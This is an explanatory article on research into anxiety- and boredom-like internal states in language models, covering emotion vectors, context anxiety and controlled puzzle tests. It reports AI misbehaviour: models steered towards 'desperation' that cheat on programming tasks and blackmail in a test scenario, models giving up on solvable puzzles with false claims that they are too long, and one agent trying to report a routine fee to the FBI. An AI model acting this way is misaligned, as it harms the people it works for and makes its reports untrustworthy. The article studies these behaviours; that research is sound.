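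These effects are large, and they don't seem to come from a general disruption of the model, since they differed between vectors. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, for example, while weakening the "nervous" vector increased it, and the model then expressed fewer moral doubts. Nervousness seems to have restrained the model a little, much as anxiety makes a rat hesitate before going for food.

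Strengthening the "desperate" vector often led the model to cheat while its prose stayed calm and methodical, so a lack of anxious language doesn't mean these vectors are inactive. This is another reason not to rely on questionnaires.

The blackmail scenario has many of the features that, according to the formal models, should produce anxiety. The agent has about seven minutes to act, is unsure what will work and faces an irreversible loss. But the scenario is also melodramatic, and a language model trained on many thrillers might respond the same way without having any stake in the outcome.

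### What the researchers do not claim

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions", meaning that the states lead the model to behave somewhat as a person with the emotion would. They say their results don't show that the model feels anything, and they leave open whether any AI system could. They add that the mechanisms may be very different from those in a human brain.

A stressed crayfish avoids light for at least half an hour, but the model's emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The researchers trained a separate detector to look for a lasting mood and found no convincing sign of one. The model can still use everything in its context window, so it might keep up a consistent mood by drawing on earlier text. The researchers leave open whether this difference in persistence matters.

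The same vectors also become active when a user or a person in a story is frightened, so they aren't specific to the model's own character. If anxiety requires an agent to represent *itself* as in danger, as LeDoux argues, these vectors alone aren't enough for it.

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release the model's internal numbers. But other researchers had already found similar emotion directions in other language models and used them to change what the models wrote.

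### Developers' reports of behaviour under pressure

Much of the talk about anxious language models comes from odd behavior that developers noticed while using them. In September 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished as if its context window were nearly full, even when it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

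*SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating coding agents, reports that agents with nearly full context windows lose track of requirements and hand in incomplete work. One agent with 180,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window began referring to functions that did not exist.

Some of these failures have a simpler explanation. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes "context rot", in which a model reasons less well as its input grows, often long before the context window is full. This would explain the invented functions as mistakes caused by too much text, whether or not the model registers the limit.

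It fits Cognition's report less well. Cognition gave the model a window of a million tokens but stopped each session at 200,000, and said that the model then behaved normally. The amount of text was no smaller than before, so the apparent limit seems to have caused the hurry. However, Cognition published no figures and was not a neutral judge of its own change.

Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes how the model played Pokémon when its team was close to defeat. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly brought up the need to heal or escape, and it sometimes stopped using a tool that had been helping it. Google called this simulated "panic" and noted that the model seemed to reason less well at such times. These observations come from playthroughs, and any player makes more mistakes at difficult moments in a game, so the difficulty may partly explain the worse play.

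The best-known anecdote about boredom in a language model is from October 2024, when Anthropic was recording a coding demonstration and Claude began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park instead. A bored programmer might do the same, but a single stray click could also explain it.

### Controlled tests

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested context anxiety with the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 12 disks need 4,095. If writing a move takes about ten tokens, the longest solution, for 12 disks, takes about 41,000. Igbinedion and colleagues say every puzzle fitted comfortably within the models' limits, typically 60,000 to 128,000 tokens.

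In one study, researchers gave 270 puzzles to six models and had a panel of other language models check the output for claims that the task was too long to complete. They counted a failure as anxious if the model gave up while making such a claim.

| Model | Share of failures counted as anxious |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
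| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Context rot can't easily explain these refusals, because each puzzle began with a nearly empty context window. But the models differ so much that giving up early doesn't seem to be something every capable agent must do. On puzzles of the same size, responses that expressed this worry were also less accurate, and those that reached a solution used 54% more tokens.

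Igbinedion and colleagues think that the models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. They asked each model afterwards how many tokens it had needed. The models overestimated by about 24% after responses that showed context anxiety and underestimated by about 19% after the others. But a model that has just declared a task too long may give a high estimate because it is consistent with that statement, so the overestimate could be a result of giving up and not its cause. Estimates collected before the attempt would be better evidence.

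"Anxiety" in this study means worry expressed in text. This worry resembles the pessimism in Zorowitz and colleagues' model, where an agent avoids a task because it expects to do badly later. Since tokens weren't scarce, the worry doesn't look like a good response to scarcity.

Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, gave four models long research and programming tasks with context limits of between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens. The models could make room by replacing earlier parts of their context with a summary. When warned that space was running out under a 64,000-token limit, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly handed in an answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly wrote a summary and carried on.

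Some models also summarised long before they needed to make room. The researchers normally told the models to consider summarising once they had used 85% of the token limit. Without this instruction, and with 128,000 tokens available, Kimi typically began at 29% and Opus at 16%. In the larger windows, Kimi and DeepSeek then scored about 8 points lower than when the surrounding software triggered the summaries. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss.

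Summarising early can also be sensible. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Kimi processed 41% fewer tokens when it managed its own context than when the software did, and scored slightly higher. The habit may suit a small context window but not a large one. Devoto and colleagues suggest that it may come from training, because Kimi's developers penalised it for overly long work. They didn't test this explanation. One of their two sets of tasks had only 22 items, so small differences in scores mean little.

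Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Andon Labs, covers long, repetitive work by having models run a vending machine business in a simulation that spans months. All the models failed badly in some runs. One treated a routine daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The breakdowns weren't clearly connected to when the context window filled up, so a lack of space probably didn't cause them. The models often got stuck on one mistaken idea, which doesn't look much like boredom, since a bored shopkeeper would neglect the machine or try something new.

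### Inherited from human writing

Most of this evidence shares a weakness, because a language model may have learned anything resembling boredom or anxiety from human writing. The model first learns to predict the next token in text written mostly by people. Representing desperation helps it predict what a character will do after receiving an eviction notice. Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant. They can't specify how the assistant should act in every situation, so the model, which Anthropic compares to a method actor, may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people.

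On this account, the "desperate" vector rises when tokens run low because people write about becoming desperate when they run out of time or money. The vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. A model that only learned this association would look the same as one in which scarcity produced desperation directly.

There is good evidence that much of the machinery is inherited. Sofroniew and colleagues derived the vectors from stories about fictional people, and they also affected the assistant's behaviour. The team also found that Sonnet 4.5 had similar patterns of emotional activation before and after its training as an assistant, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Its preferences among the 64 activities were similar too, except that the final model was less willing to do harmful things.

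Human writers had limited time and knowledge, so those limits may still be the ultimate source of the model's states. But if a language model learned anxiety from people, its anxiety did not arise independently of ours. The same is true of anxiety in mice, which share an ancestor with us.

### Do the states help?

Inherited states might persist because they are useful. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust takes this view in *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, published in The Transmitter. She argues that Claude's equivalents of emotions usually help it solve problems, though they sometimes make it behave irrationally or harmfully, as human emotions do. Her main example of a benefit is the coding session in which the model had used 501,000 tokens. She thinks the "desperate" pattern prompted it to work more efficiently.

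The evidence doesn't go that far. The vector was active while the model wrote that it needed to be efficient, but the researchers didn't change the vector's strength in that session, so they can't tell whether the model would have written the same thing without it. They also don't report that the model worked more efficiently afterwards. When they did strengthen the vector in other experiments, it led to cheating and blackmail. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a short account of the study from a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, is more cautious than Rust and calls it debatable whether such models can teach us about emotion in brains.

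Rust's view is more plausible as a claim about training. When developers reward a model for passing tests, they strengthen whatever helped it pass, including unnoticed cheating. If desperation led to more cheating, training could preserve or even increase that desperation. Penalties for long work could similarly teach a model to conserve tokens when few remain. Such a response would come from scarcity during training, so it would support the general-intelligence view much better than a response inherited from human writing.

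Training Sonnet 4.5 as an assistant made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "enthusiastic" less active. But the researchers measured this with conversational prompts, so the results don't show whether training increased the model's response to scarcity.

### Separating the explanations

The ideal test would use a model that learned without human text, but none of the models in these studies did. In a more practical experiment, developers would train two copies of the same language model on the same long tasks, giving one copy very few tokens to spare and the other plenty. Both would have learned from the same human writing, so if the "desperate" vector responded more strongly to shortages after this training in the copy trained with few tokens, scarcity would be the likely cause.

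Another experiment would test whether the states are useful. Researchers would give a model difficult but solvable tasks under tight and generous budgets, and weaken its "desperate" or "nervous" vector on half of the tasks at each budget. As a control, they would weaken an unrelated vector by the same amount. If weakening the anxious states made the model do worse only when the budget was tight, those states would be helping it cope with scarcity. This wouldn't show where the states came from, since an inherited state can also be useful.

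Sofroniew and colleagues have run part of this experiment. When they weakened "desperate" in the model during the programming tasks, it cheated less. But those tasks could not be solved without cheating, so the results can't show whether a less desperate model would do better or worse on a problem it could solve honestly.

Igbinedion and colleagues came closer by using solvable puzzles. They trained a model further on correct solutions that expressed no worry about running out of tokens. Context anxiety fell by more than half, and the model became more accurate than it did after training on all the correct solutions, including those that expressed worry. Worry therefore seems to have hindered the model on these puzzles. But the training may have removed only the expression of worry, since a model can be steered towards desperation without showing it in its writing. The puzzles also all fitted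 within the token limit, so worry could not have been useful. A fairer test would include some puzzles that were too long to finish, because useful worry would make the model stop on those and let it solve the rest.
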